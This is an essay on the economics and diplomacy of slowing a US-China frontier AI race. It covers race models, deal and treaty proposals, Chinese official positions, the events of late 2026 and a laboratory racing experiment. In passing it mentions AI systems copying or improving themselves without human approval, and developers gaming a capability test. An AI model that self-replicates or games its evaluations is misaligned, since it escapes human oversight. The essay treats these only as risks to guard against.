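How much an offer could achieve depends on how much of the race is about winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, the companies take 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the computing power they use for research, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

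In this model, halving the weight of the prize cuts the share of computing power that the companies spend on advancing AI from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. This helps a great deal, but much less than the common rule does. One company slowing down alone helps even less. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%.

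The 75% figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is instead 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and the common rule. States compete for security as well as money, so sharing the proceeds may be less effective at slowing their race.

### Offers, threats and limits

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This approach is tougher than the one in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), where they presented collaboration as the rational American response to China's progress.

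The proposal combines a deal with a trade threat. A deal that did not lock China into second place would make China less eager to race, because slowing down would no longer mean accepting defeat. The threat would only make racing more expensive. It might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also confirm Beijing's belief that the United States would misuse a lead. In the two-team example, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. The threat would probably do less harm if the United States said from the start what agreement would end it.

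Equal computing power would also make the deal harder to police. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that cheated could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Offering China more chips might therefore make it more willing to sign a pause but would also make cheating easier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team proposes a much stricter agreement. It would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. Members would gather their advanced chips in monitored data centres and ban dangerous research. In return, they could use the coalition's computing power for beneficial applications, and poorer members would get technical help. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to advanced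 chips and could not sell AI services to members. If any country, member or not, still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy the hardware.

Supervised computing power could make a smaller country less keen on its own frontier programme, if it mainly wanted to use AI. It offers much less to the United States and China, which would be supplying much of that computing power. The team expects both to join the agreement early. To stop racing, each would mainly have to believe that superintelligence would kill the winner too, and be confident that the other had stopped. A government that did not share that belief would see little in the agreement except penalties. It might also dislike the terms for leaving, which require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI data centres and expose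 it to attack if it then races.

Two leading American companies have suggested less drastic measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that the law require outside tests of frontier models and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. These rules would make American companies less afraid that a domestic rival would gain by skipping precautions, but they would not directly give China a reason to slow down.

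In Gan's model of two countries, a limit on monthly risk and a delay before new models can assist research both make the leading country's own AI safer, but they raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader late in the process, which lets a less careful follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. This is one illustrative calculation, but it suggests that the United States would need either a matching Chinese commitment or some way to slow the follower.

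In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would weaken the incentive to be first more directly, because whoever reached a limit first would have to stop there and so would gain less from arriving early. But the more faithfully everyone else stopped, the more a company or country could gain by continuing in secret. The limits would also require a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggested testing how well a model predicts text, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that developers could easily game this test.

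### What China says it wants

Chinese official statements emphasise equal rights to develop AI more than winning a race. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress and efforts to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In August China's "AI Plus" plan set targets for the spread of AI through the economy, including a 70% adoption rate for some AI products by 2027.

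Some leading Chinese scientists have also endorsed limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, joined Western researchers in calling for red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao does not speak for the government, but the statement shows that some prominent scientists in China share Western concerns about losing control of AI.

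Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They think American companies and officials have done much to create the story of a race, and that China may start racing if it comes to believe that story. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, which is odd for a country in an all-out race.

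This evidence mostly covers public statements and actions, so it can't rule out a secret programme. American officials may also doubt that China would keep its promises. A former State Department arms-control specialist, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that Beijing has long wanted talks on AI safety but is largely unwilling to make and keep strong commitments.

China has its own reasons for suspicion. The Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes how its writer mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence of policy, but it fits Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will resist any agreement that looks like managed defeat.

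If Rendall and colleagues are right, the most useful American offer might be a promise not to contain China's ordinary use of AI. That would be cheaper than paying China to abandon a bid for superintelligence, but it would conflict with the export controls that many Americans consider the best way to keep China behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the United States as still choosing between bargaining over its technology controls and enforcing them firmly.

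### What has happened since September

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported it, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Later that month, President Xi visited Washington.

Before the visit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing down. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a broad deal unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The result was closer to Campbell's forecast, as the two sides agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). García Herrero (2026),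 in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, describes an "incident line" for AI emergencies and concludes that neither government intends to slow down.

An emergency line could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not make either side less interested in winning, though regular contact might eventually help with verification.

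On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and board oversight. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the White House had given them until the end of the year to form the teams and hire the auditors. But the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model of three companies, even raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% would leave a 54% chance of catastrophe, because the companies would keep racing.

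### How an experiment could test an offer

People in a laboratory race seem to respond more to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. Each round, a player could develop AI safely and advance one step, or develop it unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

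The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their rival's last move mattered more. For a player who was level and had just played safely, seeing the rival play unsafely raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80%. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

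The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. In the game, as in the earlier model of AI races in *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback affected only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Still, the results suggest that restraint a rival can see may do more to slow a race than warnings about danger.

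The experiment did not include a demand-side offer, but the same game could test one. Researchers could randomly assign some pairs to a version in which the winner must give the loser a fifth of the prize. In other pairs, the winner would promise to share the prize but could break that promise, and others would face a fine for unsafe choices. Comparing the groups would show whether an offer works better than a threat, and how much of its effect remains when players doubt it. The setback should sometimes harm both players, as an AI disaster would.

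Such a study would need to be larger. If each person made only one choice, detecting a fall in unsafe choices from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 people in each group. Repeated choices would reduce that number, but the influence of paired players on each other would increase it.

Students or online volunteers may also behave differently from officials who fear for their country's survival. Researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis in repeated war games and vary only the offer. They should record separately whether a country without frontier AI starts a programme and whether the two leading countries cut their precautions, since an offer might change one decision but not the other.
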